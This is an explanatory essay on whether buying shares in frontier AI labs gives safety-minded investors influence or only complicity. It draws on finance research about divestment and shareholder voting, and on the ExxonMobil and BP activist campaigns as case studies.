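# Owning Shares in Frontier AI Labs: Influence over Safety or Complicity

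## How owning shares might change a company

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. This takes a great deal of money, and labs raise part of it by selling shares, which are units of ownership. Some buyers believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm. Those who hold a stake in a lab at least partly to reduce that harm are safety-motivated investors, and people who share their worry disagree about whether investing for this reason makes sense. A stake might give its owner leverage, meaning the ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise have done. Or it might only supply the lab with money and give the owner a financial reason to want the lab to grow. Critics call the second case complicity, meaning partial responsibility for a harm that someone else directly causes.

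Suppose a teacher has $500,000 in retirement savings, nearly all of it in funds that hold the whole stock market. She is worried about AI and is considering buying $10,000 of shares in a listed lab worth $1 trillion, which would give her one hundred-millionth of the company. Would her purchase change how the lab behaves? Would it if ten million people like her did the same and together owned a tenth of the shares? Economists have studied such questions for decades, mostly about polluters, and the answers depend on what a share allows its owner to do.

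### What a share carries

A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after paying its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The owner makes money through dividends, if the directors decide to pay any, or by selling the share for more than she paid. Most shares also carry a vote, typically one per share. A shareholder in an American company has some smaller legal rights too. She can read its financial reports, ask to inspect certain records if she has a proper purpose, and sue directors on the company's behalf when they breach their duties. But courts leave ordinary business judgments to directors, so a shareholder who merely thinks that a lab releases its models too quickly has little basis for a lawsuit.

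Shareholders elect the directors, who hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive, but they do not run the company themselves. In most years the sitting board nominates one candidate for each seat and nobody runs against them, so its candidates are hard to defeat. A shareholder who wants someone else on the board has to nominate her own candidates and pay to campaign for them among the other shareholders. Shareholders also vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, and those who meet certain conditions can put a resolution to the annual meeting. In the United States these resolutions are usually advisory, so the board may ignore one even if a majority backs it.

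Few shareholders attend the meeting. They vote by proxy, sending in their votes beforehand, and when a fund holds the shares, the fund manager normally votes them. Through her index funds, the teacher probably already owns small stakes in several companies that build AI, and the fund managers vote those shares for her.

All this assumes that the shares carry votes and that nobody else holds most of the votes. In a controlled company, one holder or group has more than half of the votes for electing directors, so the other owners can express an opinion but cannot outvote them. Some labs sell shares with little or no voting power.

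Her effect on the company also depends on whom she buys from. In a primary purchase she buys new shares from the company, which receives her money and can spend it on chips and researchers. In a secondary purchase she buys existing shares from another holder, and the company receives nothing directly. Almost all the trading on a stock exchange is secondary. Those trades still affect the company, because they set the price at which it could sell new shares later.

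### From ownership to behaviour

A small investor who buys shares can vote against directors who neglect safety or help elect others, and new directors can replace the chief executive. She can ask to meet privately with management. She would rarely get a meeting, but big funds have them regularly, and an executive who wants their support at the next annual meeting has some reason to listen. She can also sell her shares, or never buy any. If enough people do that, the share price falls, the lab has to give up more ownership for each dollar it raises, and some of its projects are no longer profitable. Selling publicly may also hurt the lab's standing with recruits, customers and legislators. Or she can keep the shares, leave the lab alone, and spend her profits on AI safety research.

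Spending the profits does not require the lab to change. It gives her no leverage in the sense above, and its value depends on how much the shares earn and what she spends the money on.

Economists group most of the other routes under two terms that Albert Hirschman introduced in 1970, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when an investor sells, a customer shops elsewhere or a worker resigns. Voice means staying and pressing for change. For shareholders, exit is divestment, which means selling a holding or refusing to buy one because of what the company does. Voice is engagement, which means talking to management, filing proposals and voting. The two conflict because a shareholder who sells gives up her vote to the buyer. Jules van Binsbergen, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that the person who buys a share sold by an ethical investor probably cares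 less about the company's conduct than the seller did. As an extreme example, he said that if divestment drove a company's share price down to a dollar, its chief executive could buy the whole company for very little, and the critics would have no votes left.

### What selling does to the cost of capital

So if selling shares is to influence a company, much of the effect has to come through the share price. The cost of capital is the return that investors demand before they will fund a company. A firm will go ahead with a project that earns 9% a year if its investors demand 8%, but not if they demand 10%. In principle, a boycott of a company's shares can shrink the company by raising its cost of capital, without any shareholder vote.

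Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect should be. They started from the textbook model of share prices, in which investors like return and dislike risk, and solved it twice. In the first version all investors are alike and everyone holds a slice of the whole market. In the second, some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, and everybody else has to hold all of them. The others agree to do so only at a lower price, which is to say for a higher expected return, and that higher return is the dirty companies' higher cost of capital. To a close approximation, the gap in the cost of capital between dirty and clean companies widens by

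MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

where MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that shares have historically earned over safe assets. Berk and van Binsbergen set it at 6% a year. The three parameters that describe the boycott are V, γ and ρ.

V is the dirty companies' fraction of total market value. When V is small, the remaining investors can buy these companies' shares without distorting their own portfolios much, so they require little compensation for holding them.

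γ is the fraction of all invested wealth that belongs to people who refuse dirty shares. It enters as γ/(1 − γ), the ratio of boycotting money to the money that must take up the slack. When 2% of wealth boycotts, each remaining dollar has to absorb only about 2% more than before. At 50% the ratio is 1, and at 80% it is 4, so a boycott that does almost nothing for most of its growth gains force very late.

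ρ is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares, and this is the parameter that kills the effect. If an oil company's shares rise and fall with everything else, an investor can swap some clean shares for oil shares and carry nearly the same risk as before. He needs almost no inducement. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of the dirty shares' ups and downs that clean shares cannot reproduce. With a correlation of 1 it is zero, and no boycott of any size short of everyone would move the price.

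Berk and van Binsbergen classed companies in the FTSE4Good US index, which must meet certain social and environmental standards, as clean. They classed the rest of the broader American index as dirty. Dirty companies made up 27% of market value, the correlation was 0.93, and ethical funds held about 2% of mutual fund money. Multiplying 6% by 0.27 gives 1.62%. Multiplying that by 0.02/0.98 gives 0.033%, and multiplying again by 1 − 0.93², or 0.135, gives a little over 0.004%. Their own figure is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. If a company paid for a $1 billion data centre entirely by selling shares, investors would demand about $45,000 more a year.

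| Who and what counts | Ethical money (γ) | Dirty share of market (V) | Correlation (ρ) | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical index, ethical funds | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Same index, industry groups' count of ethical money | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| Dirty means that no ethical fund holds the stock | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |

Jonathan Berk, who teaches finance at Stanford, gave slightly lower figures from an earlier round of the work in Stanford Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. His figure was 0.35 basis points (less than 0.01 of a percentage point), or 8 basis points (0.08 of a percentage point) using an estimate of ethical money by the US SIF Foundation, a trade group that promotes such investing. Berk thinks that estimate is almost certainly too high. He said at least 86% of investors would have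 to hold only clean shares to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point. The later summary by Berk and van Binsbergen puts the requirement at over 80% of the market, and solving the formula above for γ gives 82%.

AI labs are a narrower and more volatile target than a quarter of the American economy, which could change the result. Suppose that listed labs made up 5% of the market, that their correlation with the rest of it was only 0.7, and that investors with 2% of the money refused to hold them. The formula then gives an effect of 0.3 basis points. Its full version also multiplies by the square of the dirty shares' volatility relative to the market's, which Berk and van Binsbergen drop because the two are about equal in their data. If lab shares were twice as volatile as the market, the effect would be four times as large, or 1.2 basis points. These inputs are guesses, but the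 effect would have to be about 80 times larger still to reach one percentage point.

Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in actual prices. If ethical investors move the cost of capital, a company's share price should jump when it enters an ethical index and drop when it leaves. Using the index's membership from 2002 to 2021, they regressed quarterly returns on whether a company was in the index and whether it had just joined or left. Joining was associated with a price rise of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The implied change in the cost of capital is even smaller, because a small change in the return investors demand compounds over many years of profit into a much larger change in price. Average returns also hardly differed between members and non-members.

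That tests the effect of ethical money only at the size it had then. The biggest fund tracking the index managed $12 billion in a stock market worth about $50 trillion, so a large jump would have been very surprising. The result fits the formula well for small amounts of ethical money, but it doesn't directly test a boycott by half of all investors, for which the formula is the only guide.

This affects the teacher's option of keeping the shares and giving away the profits. Van Binsbergen pointed out that if a boycott worked, people who ignored it would earn higher returns, and a donor could spend the extra money on safety. But the extra return equals the rise in the lab's cost of capital, so if boycotts barely hurt a lab, its shareholders gain little extra to donate.

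All of this concerns trade in existing shares, where buyers are plentiful. Berk and van Binsbergen think buying new shares from a company can matter much more if the money funds a worthwhile project that nobody else would fund. They think refusing to fund a project that promises a good profit changes little, because others will step in. Whether others would fund a young lab that now depends on a few backers is an empirical question, and the answer also bears on whether those backers are complicit.

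### A vote among people who care a little

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) gives the fullest theoretical comparison of selling shares and voting them. Its model has many identical firms. Each can stay dirty and do harm worth h to the world, or pay a cost d to become clean. Cleaning up is worth it for society whenever h is greater than d. Investors differ in how much they care about others, measured by a weight λ between 0 and 1. An investor with λ = 0.1 would pay up to ten cents to bring other people a dollar of benefit.

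A sole owner pays the whole cost of cleaning up, d, and values the reduction in harm, h, at λh, so he cleans up only if λh exceeds d. If λ is 0.1, the reduction in harm must be more than ten times the cost, so a lot of worthwhile cleaning would never happen.

Now split the same firm among r equal shareholders and let them vote. Each votes as if her ballot decided the matter, since that is the only case in which it counts. If the firm becomes clean she loses d/r. The world gains h, and the other shareholders lose the rest of the cost, (1 − 1/r)d. She weighs both of those by λ, and so she votes for clean if

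−d/r + λ[h − (1 − 1/r)d] > 0

As r grows, her own loss shrinks towards zero, while the benefit to the world stays the same. In the limit, the condition becomes h > d for anyone whose λ is above zero, which is the rule a benevolent planner would apply. If most shareholders care even a little, the majority picks the socially best outcome, and the minority has to share the cost, much as taxpayers do. The result also holds when shareholders vote on all their firms at once, because the personal loss and the benefit to the world grow together.

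Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have incinerated a toxic compound called PFOA but instead released it into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost $19 million in 1984 dollars, while the pollution caused $350 million in social damage. The Bronfman family held about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million and left everyone else about $335 million better off. A family in that position prefers to pollute if its λ is below about 0.01. A small investor with $500,000 spread over the whole market would have lost only 19 cents from incineration. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the Bronfmans had any part in the decision.

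The teacher's position is similar. If a safety measure costs her lab $1 billion, she bears $10 of it, while a founder who owns a tenth of the company bears $100 million. Corporate governance experts usually like large shareholders because they have a motive to monitor management. But in this model, large shareholders are the wrong people to consult about harm to outsiders, and the same would be true of a lab's early employees who have most of their wealth in its stock.

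Exit works differently in the model. A fraction μ of investors announce that they will hold only clean firms. Managers want the highest share price they can get, so some clean up their firms to attract these investors, until clean and dirty firms have the same price. By then, every firm's price has fallen by μd. The lower price leads investors who do not care whether a firm is clean to buy more shares in dirty firms, which undoes part of the effect. According to Broccardo and colleagues, if 10% of investors divest, fewer than 10% of firms become clean. Divesting from a single company has no effect, because the indifferent investors buy its shares, the sellers put the proceeds into other shares, and no price moves. The same is true for a teacher who boycotts one lab and puts the money into the rest of the market.

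An investor who divests gives up some return, and she has to weigh that against the small amount of extra cleaning her own exit causes. In the model, nobody divests if λh is below three quarters of d for even the most caring investor. With DuPont's numbers, the threshold is a λ of 0.04, which means she must be willing to give up 19 cents to do $4.70 worth of good. Voting only requires someone willing to give up 19 cents to do $331 million worth of good.

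When most shareholders are selfish, the ranking reverses and exit does better than voice. A majority with λ = 0 always votes to stay dirty, so voice achieves nothing. Exit can still turn some firms clean if a minority cares enough, though never all the firms worth cleaning up. It can also make firms clean up when doing so costs more than the harm, because investors' reasons for leaving need not depend on how h compares with d.

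### What the voting result takes for granted

The model assumes that every share has a vote, that the vote is binding, and that a majority can win. Real shareholders seldom have such a vote. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, say there is currently no binding vote on whether a firm should be clean or dirty. This kind of engagement is also infeasible where one person holds most of the votes, and Broccardo and colleagues give Mark Zuckerberg's position at Facebook as an example. They also expect founders who foresee such votes to write protections into the company's charter, such as a class of shares that gives them extra votes. For an AI lab, this assumption about voting matters more than any other, because shareholders whose votes cannot win get none of the benefit that voice has in the model.

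The model also assumes that everyone knows h and d. That assumption may be reasonable for a toxin whose harm can be measured, but with frontier AI, people mostly argue about how large the harm is. A shareholder who cares about others but thinks the danger is exaggerated will vote the same way as a selfish one. Managers also know more than shareholders about what a precaution would cost and what it would achieve. Shareholders can also be too strict, because a diversified majority that counts only the harm avoided and ignores the cost to other owners will vote for excessive measures.

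In the economic model, each firm's output is fixed, so a firm that cleans up never loses customers to one that does not. AI labs, however, compete with one another. If a lab holds back a model for six months of testing and a rival releases a similar one in the meantime, the delay costs the first lab money and may prevent very little harm.

Somebody has to pay to put the question on the ballot, and no small shareholder would do so for a 19-cent stake in the outcome. Broccardo and colleagues suggest a green fund that charges its savers a fee and uses the money to file proposals. If a proposal costs $1 million, only people with a λ above about 0.003 would join in the DuPont case, and only if they expected the majority to vote their way. Ordinary funds now hold most shares, so the managers who vote those shares also need to know what savers want. A fund can survey its savers, let them vote their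 portion of the shares, as BlackRock has begun to do, or advertise how it votes so that savers can choose a fund on that basis.

The last problem is that a takeover can reverse a vote to become clean. After the vote, the firm is worth d less than it would be dirty. A selfish bidder can offer shareholders a price between the two values, buy the firm, and turn it dirty again at a profit. Even shareholders who care will sell, because each assumes that her few shares will not decide the matter and does not want to get a lower price by holding out. American companies now have strong defences against unwanted bids, so this is less of a worry than it once was.

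Berk and van Binsbergen recommend voice for a more practical reason. An investor may need only a few more votes to change one company's policy, whereas changing the cost of capital requires most of the market to be on her side. In van Binsbergen's example, 51% of a company's shares are against a green proposal and 49% are for it, so whoever buys a little over 1% from the opponents decides the outcome. This is true, but it applies only when the vote is already close.

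Shareholders' preferences may also reach managers without any vote. In *Influence without Activism*, Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) followed 29 American state pension funds and the emissions of 5,241 industrial facilities belonging to 685 listed companies between 2010 and 2021. They counted a fund as green to the extent that Democrats controlled its board or its state's governorship. Green funds' stakes change when elections shift that control, and when swings in the funds' other assets force them to buy or sell shares to rebalance. Neither has much to do with what a given factory emits. When green funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions at its plants fell by about 3% over the next four years. Larger stakes held by other pension funds had no such effect. Shareholder proposals did not become more common or more successful, and votes against directors did not increase.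 The effect was stronger for funds that talk to management directly, which suggests that private talks contributed to it.

Green funds held only 0.9% of the average company in the sample, so a one-percentage-point increase, enough to produce that 3% cut, meant roughly doubling their stake. Power companies made their cuts mainly by generating less electricity. By contrast, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible investment funds, which market themselves to savers as ethical, pick companies that already behave better, do not significantly change those companies' behavior, and hardly ever file proposals. Perhaps managers listen to a state pension fund that has held their shares for years and calls them, but ignore a fund that picks companies using a checklist. That would make the two findings compatible, though neither study tested this. Neither study looked at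 investors with stakes as small as $10,000.

### The case for staying out

The theoretical case for exit is older than the case against it. In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) built the first full model of a boycott of polluters' shares. The boycott leaves fewer investors holding the shares, so each bears more risk and the price falls. A polluter can escape the lower price by cleaning up, and it will if the higher cost of capital outweighs the cost of reform. With realistic inputs, no polluter reformed until green investors controlled more than 20% of funds, and at the time they controlled at most 10%.

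Twenty percent is far below Berk and van Binsbergen's 80%, but the two figures measure different effects. It takes 80% to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point, but only 20% to make the first polluter reform, because a company that can reform cheaply needs little pressure. How weak exit is therefore depends partly on what investors ask for. A boycott too weak to stop a lab from training its next model might still persuade it to pay for some outside testing, if the testing cost almost nothing and the lab were sure that the boycotters would then come back.

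In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, divesting also becomes more worthwhile for each investor as more of them do it. In some conditions, the same group of investors could settle on either no divestment or divestment by everyone who cares, and one large, visible institution can tip them from the first to the second. Broccardo and colleagues mention the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund, which publishes all its holdings, so anyone can check whether it has sold. Private investors have trouble making believable promises to stay divested, because once firms have cleaned up, they would want to buy back into the dirty ones, which earn more and cost the same.

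More importantly, they concede that their model takes people's preferences as fixed, and that exit is better than voice at changing them. A shareholder vote makes the news twice at most, at its announcement and at its result, while a divestment campaign makes news whenever another famous name joins. Research on consumer boycotts similarly finds that successful ones mostly work by damaging the target's reputation rather than its sales. A determined minority that could never win a vote can succeed this way, whether or not its cause is good. Exit by workers may be even more effective, because highly qualified people are harder to replace than shareholders, and their refusal to join a firm affects it sooner. For a lab that competes for a small pool of researchers, a researcher's resignation probably matters more than the sale of that researcher's shares.

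Even if a boycott succeeds in raising a company's cost of capital, it may make the company behave worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) estimated how companies' environmental impact responds to changes in their cost of capital. Green firms became hardly any greener when capital was cheaper, while brown firms became significantly browner when it was more expensive. If labs behaved like brown firms, a successful boycott could leave them short of cash and cutting corners on safety. Labs may not behave like that, but the result means investors can't assume that a weak boycott is at worst harmless.

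Edmans and colleagues look for a middle way between boycotting and buying. In their model, one large investor faces a company in an industry that always does some harm. The manager can reform the company, which reduces the harm but also lowers the company's value. If the investor permanently excludes the company, she lowers its share price as much as she can and it expands less, but the manager gains nothing by reforming. They compare this to paying an employee a flat salary. Under the alternative, which they call tilting, the investor generally stays out of the industry but holds the company's shares if and only if it reforms. This rewards the manager for reforming, but it also helps a harmful company grow.

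Tilting works better than exclusion when the corrective step is cheap and removes much of the harm, and when the manager cares a good deal about the share price. Exclusion works better when a company can do little to correct the harm, as with controversial weapons. Oil companies are candidates for tilting because they can develop clean energy. Profit-seeking traders who buy whatever the investor shuns weaken both strategies, but they weaken exclusion more. The reasoning also covers new money, such as a venture capitalist's investment in a start-up. For those who think a careful AI lab is possible, it gives the best theoretical argument for owning shares in only the most careful one. The same model supports owning none of them for those who think every frontier lab is more like a maker of cluster bombs.

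The argument depends on three conditions that a sincere investor may not meet. She has to be big enough to move the price, which rules out the teacher on her own. Her holding has to depend on what the lab does, because an owner who would keep her shares through any broken promise does not reward good conduct. And the lab's manager has to believe that she will buy after the lab reforms. An investor who cares only about harm will not want to, because by then the reform has happened and her money would only help the lab expand. The manager can foresee this and does not reform. An investor who also wants a profit will still buy, which makes her promise credible. In the current version of the paper, where the investor cannot commit in advance, Edmans and colleagues find that reform occurs only when her social concern is neither weak nor very strong. Fuller disclosure of a company's conduct can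 also backfire, because share prices then reflect the cost of reform more exactly, and a manager who watches the price has less reason to undertake it. This is a problem for safety-motivated shareholders, because asking the lab to publish more is among the easiest requests they can make.

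## Oil companies: board contests and shareholder votes

In 2021 a new investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares persuaded other shareholders to replace three of the oil company's twelve directors, despite strong opposition from management. Few real cases come closer to the model in which voice works better than exit, because the shares carried ordinary votes, nobody held a majority of them, and the board had to accept the result. Exxon has published years of figures since then, so readers can check what the campaign achieved.

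### How a $40 million stake won three seats

The firm, Engine No. 1, opened in December 2020 with about $250 million. According to Argus Media's *Investors challenge ExxonMobil on multiple fronts*, it spent $40 million of this on Exxon shares. Within a week of opening, it announced that it would nominate four directors.

Its letter to the board, in Engine No. 1's *Schedule 14A* (2020), is mostly about money. Exxon's shareholders had lost 20% over ten years, including dividends, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had gained 277%. The return on capital in oil and gas production had fallen from about 35% a year in 2001–2010 to about 6% in 2015–2019. Exxon had still planned in 2018 to spend about $30 billion a year and raise output by a quarter, to about 5 million barrels a day by 2025. (Output figures here count natural gas as the equivalent amount of oil.) None of the independent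 directors had energy industry experience beyond Exxon's board. Engine No. 1 asked for directors who did, stricter tests for new drilling projects, more investment in clean energy, and executive pay tied to shareholders' returns.

The letter treats climate change as a financial risk. If governments cut oil use, Exxon would have few other businesses to fall back on, and investors were already marking down its long-term value for that reason. Engine No. 1 also wanted Exxon to set targets for all three categories of emissions that companies report. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else, which for an oil company is mostly what customers emit when they burn its fuel.

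According to the letter, a company's impact on the world and its value to shareholders almost always go together in the long run. This argument made the campaign much easier to win. In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, a majority of shareholders has to care about other people for a vote to succeed. Engine No. 1 told shareholders that they would make money, so even those who cared about nobody else had a reason to vote for its candidates.

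*The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) reports that Charlie Penner, the campaign's leader, held more than a hundred meetings with large shareholders. CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, owned over $300 million of Exxon stock and backed him from the first day. Exxon responded by adding three directors of its own choosing, which won over the hedge fund D.E. Shaw.

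Most of the votes had to come from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds. Together they held about 21% of Exxon's shares, and since only 72% of shares voted, they had close to 30% of the votes cast. Ball, Miller and Westcott (2021), in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, list which candidates each of them supported:

| Engine No. 1's candidate | Background | Index managers in favour | Votes (millions) | Won a seat |
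|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Renewable fuels at the refiner Neste | All three | 1,511 | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | Oil refining | BlackRock, Vanguard | 1,426 | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | Former US energy official | BlackRock, State Street | 1,218 | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | Wind turbines | None | 295 | No |

Karsner beat the nearest management candidate by about 73 million votes, or 1.7% of all shares. That margin was roughly 85 times Engine No. 1's holding but about a quarter of BlackRock's, so BlackRock alone could have kept Karsner off the board. Runevad had the support of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, and of the British asset manager Legal & General. None of the three index managers backed him, and he finished far behind.

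The index managers' reasons for their votes are less clear. ISS, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, recommended three of the four candidates, but its analysts thought Engine No. 1's core argument was about operating performance. BlackRock said its votes reflected concern about Exxon's strategy and long-term financial performance. It also voted to keep Darren Woods, the chief executive, which annoyed environmental groups, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*. At the same meeting, a proposal for a report on Exxon's climate lobbying got 64% of votes, while one for a report on its environmental spending got 5%. In Van Wert's reading, climate proposals did much better when their sponsors presented them as questions of good governance.

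The timing also helped. Exxon lost $22 billion in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil, and many shareholders were unhappy before Engine No. 1 existed. A safety-motivated investor might win the same managers' votes at a lab that was losing money and had an inexperienced board. But the Exxon vote is weak evidence of whether those managers would support delaying a profitable model.

### What Exxon did next

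Exxon's output rose to almost exactly the level that Engine No. 1 had opposed. ExxonMobil (2026) reported 4.99 million barrels a day for the last quarter of 2025, which met the target that the letter had criticised, on the original schedule. The average for the year was 4.74 million, the highest in more than 40 years. Output has been lower in 2026, at about 4.5 million, but EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Targets 5 Million Barrels of Oil Equivalent a Day in 2027* (2026) reports that Exxon intends to raise it by about a tenth in 2027. Under the long-term plan that ExxonMobil (2025) published last December, output would reach 5.5 million barrels a day by 2030.

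Capital spending followed the same path. Shortly before Engine No. 1 published its letter, Exxon had cut its plan for 2022–2025 to between $20 billion and $25 billion a year. In 2025 it spent $29 billion. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, and Exxon had also grown by buying Pioneer, a large Texan oil producer. Engine No. 1's three directors went along with that purchase, according to *The Revolution That Wasn't*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A spokesman for the fund explained that the world needs oil and gas in the short term. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, said that Engine No. 1 had made no "discernible difference" to Exxon's approach to climate change, which the fund disputed.

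Engine No. 1's best evidence is Exxon's increased spending on cleaner technology. In its 2020 annual report, Exxon planned to spend $3 billion on hydrogen and carbon capture over five years, or about $0.6 billion a year. Its latest plan has about $20 billion for lower-emission investments between 2025 and 2030, or over $3 billion a year. The true increase is smaller than these figures suggest because the second covers more kinds of project, including lithium and work to reduce other companies' emissions. The plan a year earlier was also $10 billion larger, according to JPT's *Exxon Eases Up on Low-Carbon Push*. Exxon says the pace of investment will depend on government policy, which may explain both the rise and the fall better than the board's composition does.

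Exxon did set targets for its own emissions. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net zero by 2050, but only for Scopes 1 and 2, which leaves out about 80% of its total emissions (Barrett, 2022, *Exxon’s new 2050 net-zero ‘ambition’ ignores 80% of its emissions*). Its 2030 targets are mainly for emissions per ton of output, and it expects to meet them all in 2026.

ExxonMobil's *Metrics and data* (2026) shows that Scope 1 and 2 emissions from the sites the company operates fell from 120 million tons in 2016 to 105 million in 2021 and 97 million in 2025. They fell by about 3 million tons a year before the contest and 2 million a year after it. The comparison is rough, because the pandemic affected 2021 and output grew after that, which makes cuts harder. Still, it shows no sign that the new directors sped up the decline.

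Exxon does not set targets for its customers' emissions (Scope 3) and calls the accounting behind such targets "flawed and counterproductive". Its production led to 570 million tons of these emissions in 2019, according to S&P Global (2021), and 700 million in 2025, an increase many times larger than the cut in Exxon's own emissions. Some of the increase came from Pioneer, whose wells were already producing oil before Exxon bought it, so the world's emissions rose by less than Exxon's did.

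Investors who voted for Engine No. 1's candidates to make money did well. Exxon's return on capital rose from minus 9% in 2020 to 25% in 2022, then fell to 9% in 2025. Its shareholders earned about 29% a year over the five years to the end of 2025. Most oil companies recovered from the pandemic, and the five-year period starts near the bottom, so the new directors can't be given much credit without a comparison with similar companies. But Engine No. 1 had built its coalition on the claim that higher profits and lower emissions went together. That stopped being true when oil became very profitable again, and the fund managers who had voted for better returns had no reason to object to more drilling.

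Exxon might have grown even faster with its old board. Three directors out of twelve can ask questions and request studies, but they need four more votes to decide anything. The contest probably contributed to the emissions pledges, several of which came during or soon after it, so Engine No. 1 had some leverage. There is much less evidence that it influenced how much oil Exxon produces.

### Exxon's lawsuit and the fall in support

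For Exxon's 2024 annual meeting, the American investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch campaign group Follow This proposed that the company cut emissions faster, including those of its customers. Companies that want to leave a proposal off the ballot normally ask the staff of the US securities regulator for their view, but Exxon sued both groups in a federal court in Texas. It argued that the groups had bought shares to shrink its business, and that shareholders had already rejected similar proposals.

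Arjuna and Follow This withdrew the proposal within two weeks, but Exxon continued the case. The judge dismissed the claim against Follow This for lack of jurisdiction. He ended the rest of the case in June 2024, after Arjuna promised not to file another climate proposal at Exxon, without deciding whether Exxon could lawfully have excluded the original one. CalPERS voted against the whole board in protest, but shareholders re-elected every director.

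The suit raised the potential cost of filing a shareholder proposal. Someone with a few thousand dollars of stock can afford to file one, but few such shareholders can afford to defend a federal lawsuit over it. Anyone considering a proposal at a rich AI lab would have to allow for the risk of a similar suit.

By then, support for climate proposals was already falling across the American market. *Investor support for climate action plummets in the U.S* (Follow This, 2025) reports that 14 environmental proposals won a majority in 2022 and none did in 2025. Average support fell from 18% to 10% between 2024 and 2025. Follow This is a campaigner with a stake in the subject, but *The Evolving Investor Approach to Climate* (Keatinge, 2025) also reports no majorities in 2025 and falling support for proposals on emissions targets.

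The 2026 season was slightly better for climate campaigners. Environmental proposals again won no majorities, but average support rose by a third to 16.5%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Ballotpedia's *No ESG-related shareholder proposals pass in 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that one climate proposal got about 47%. The average may have risen because sponsors of weak proposals gave up, rather than because investors changed their minds. Mayer Brown's *The 2026 proxy season shareholder proposal trends* (2026) estimates that shareholders submitted 789 proposals on all subjects, down from 951 the year before, after the regulator largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude them.

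### BP and an activist who wanted more oil

At BP, the same tools worked in the other direction. In 2020 its managers planned to cut oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, a far bigger commitment than anything Exxon had offered. BP's shares did worse than its rivals'. By February 2025, Elliott Management, a hedge fund that presses companies for higher returns, had built a stake that turned out to be about 5%. Later that month, BP abandoned the planned output cut, raised planned oil and gas spending to about $10 billion a year, and cut planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year.

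Elliott didn't have to win a vote, because its percentage stake in BP was about 250 times Engine No. 1's in Exxon, and BP's managers knew that other shareholders were unhappy with the returns. Climate-minded investors were also unhappy, because BP had changed its plan without asking them. At the next annual meeting, about a quarter of the votes went against the chairman, who had already agreed to leave, but BP kept the new plan.

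But Elliott may not have caused the change. BP had reduced the planned cut from 40% to 25% two years earlier, and it was already moving back towards oil when Elliott's stake became public. Activists like to buy into companies where their side is close to winning, which makes them look more powerful than they are. Similarly, Engine No. 1 may not have caused Exxon's emissions cuts, which were already under way.

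Giving shareholders more power over a company makes it safer only if the shareholders who use that power want safety. At a lab whose shares have trailed its competitors', the investor with a 5% stake might well think its safety testing takes too long.

### Whether engagement causes the change

Two companies are too few to show how often engagement works, and most engagement happens in private. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, is the best-known study of private engagement. It uses one large institutional investor's internal records of 2,152 attempts to change the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 listed American companies between 1999 and 2009. Of these attempts, 18% succeeded. Success was more likely at companies that cared about their reputation and could afford the change, and working with other investors helped with environmental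 and social requests. Share prices rose unusually after successful engagements but not after failed ones.

An 18% success rate is encouraging if the requests mattered and the companies would otherwise have done nothing. The study can't establish either. The investor chose which companies to approach and recorded its own successes, and some companies that agreed may already have been planning the change. The share prices don't settle this, because a company in good shape can more easily agree to a request, and its shares might have done well anyway. Many requests were also for something modest, such as better disclosure, which is a much smaller change than producing less of what the company sells.

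José Azar and colleagues (2021) found in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street focused their engagement on large, high-emitting companies in which they held big stakes. Among companies in the MSCI indexes, those in which the three held larger stakes went on to emit less, and the relationship was stronger in later years, when the managers had publicly committed themselves to such issues.

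An index fund buys whatever is in the index, so selection is less of a problem here than with an ethical fund. But the size of its stake depends on which indexes include a company and on how many shares founders or governments keep off the market. Companies that differ in these ways may also differ in how fast they cut emissions. Kahn and colleagues' study of state pension funds avoids this problem and is better evidence that shareholders can cause cuts. However, when the power companies in that study generated less electricity, their customers may have bought the difference elsewhere.

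The largest organised attempt at engagement is Climate Action 100+, a coalition of several hundred investors formed in 2017 to press the companies with the highest emissions. Many of these companies have since adopted net-zero targets, but so have many others, and governments and customers were asking for the same thing. *Decarbonizing Institutional Investor Portfolios* (Vaska Atta-Darkua and colleagues, 2023) found that investors who joined climate initiatives made their portfolios greener mainly by shifting money towards companies that already emitted less. It found little evidence that these investors had got companies to cut emissions. Investors can report a cleaner portfolio either way, so the members' own figures are a poor guide to their influence.

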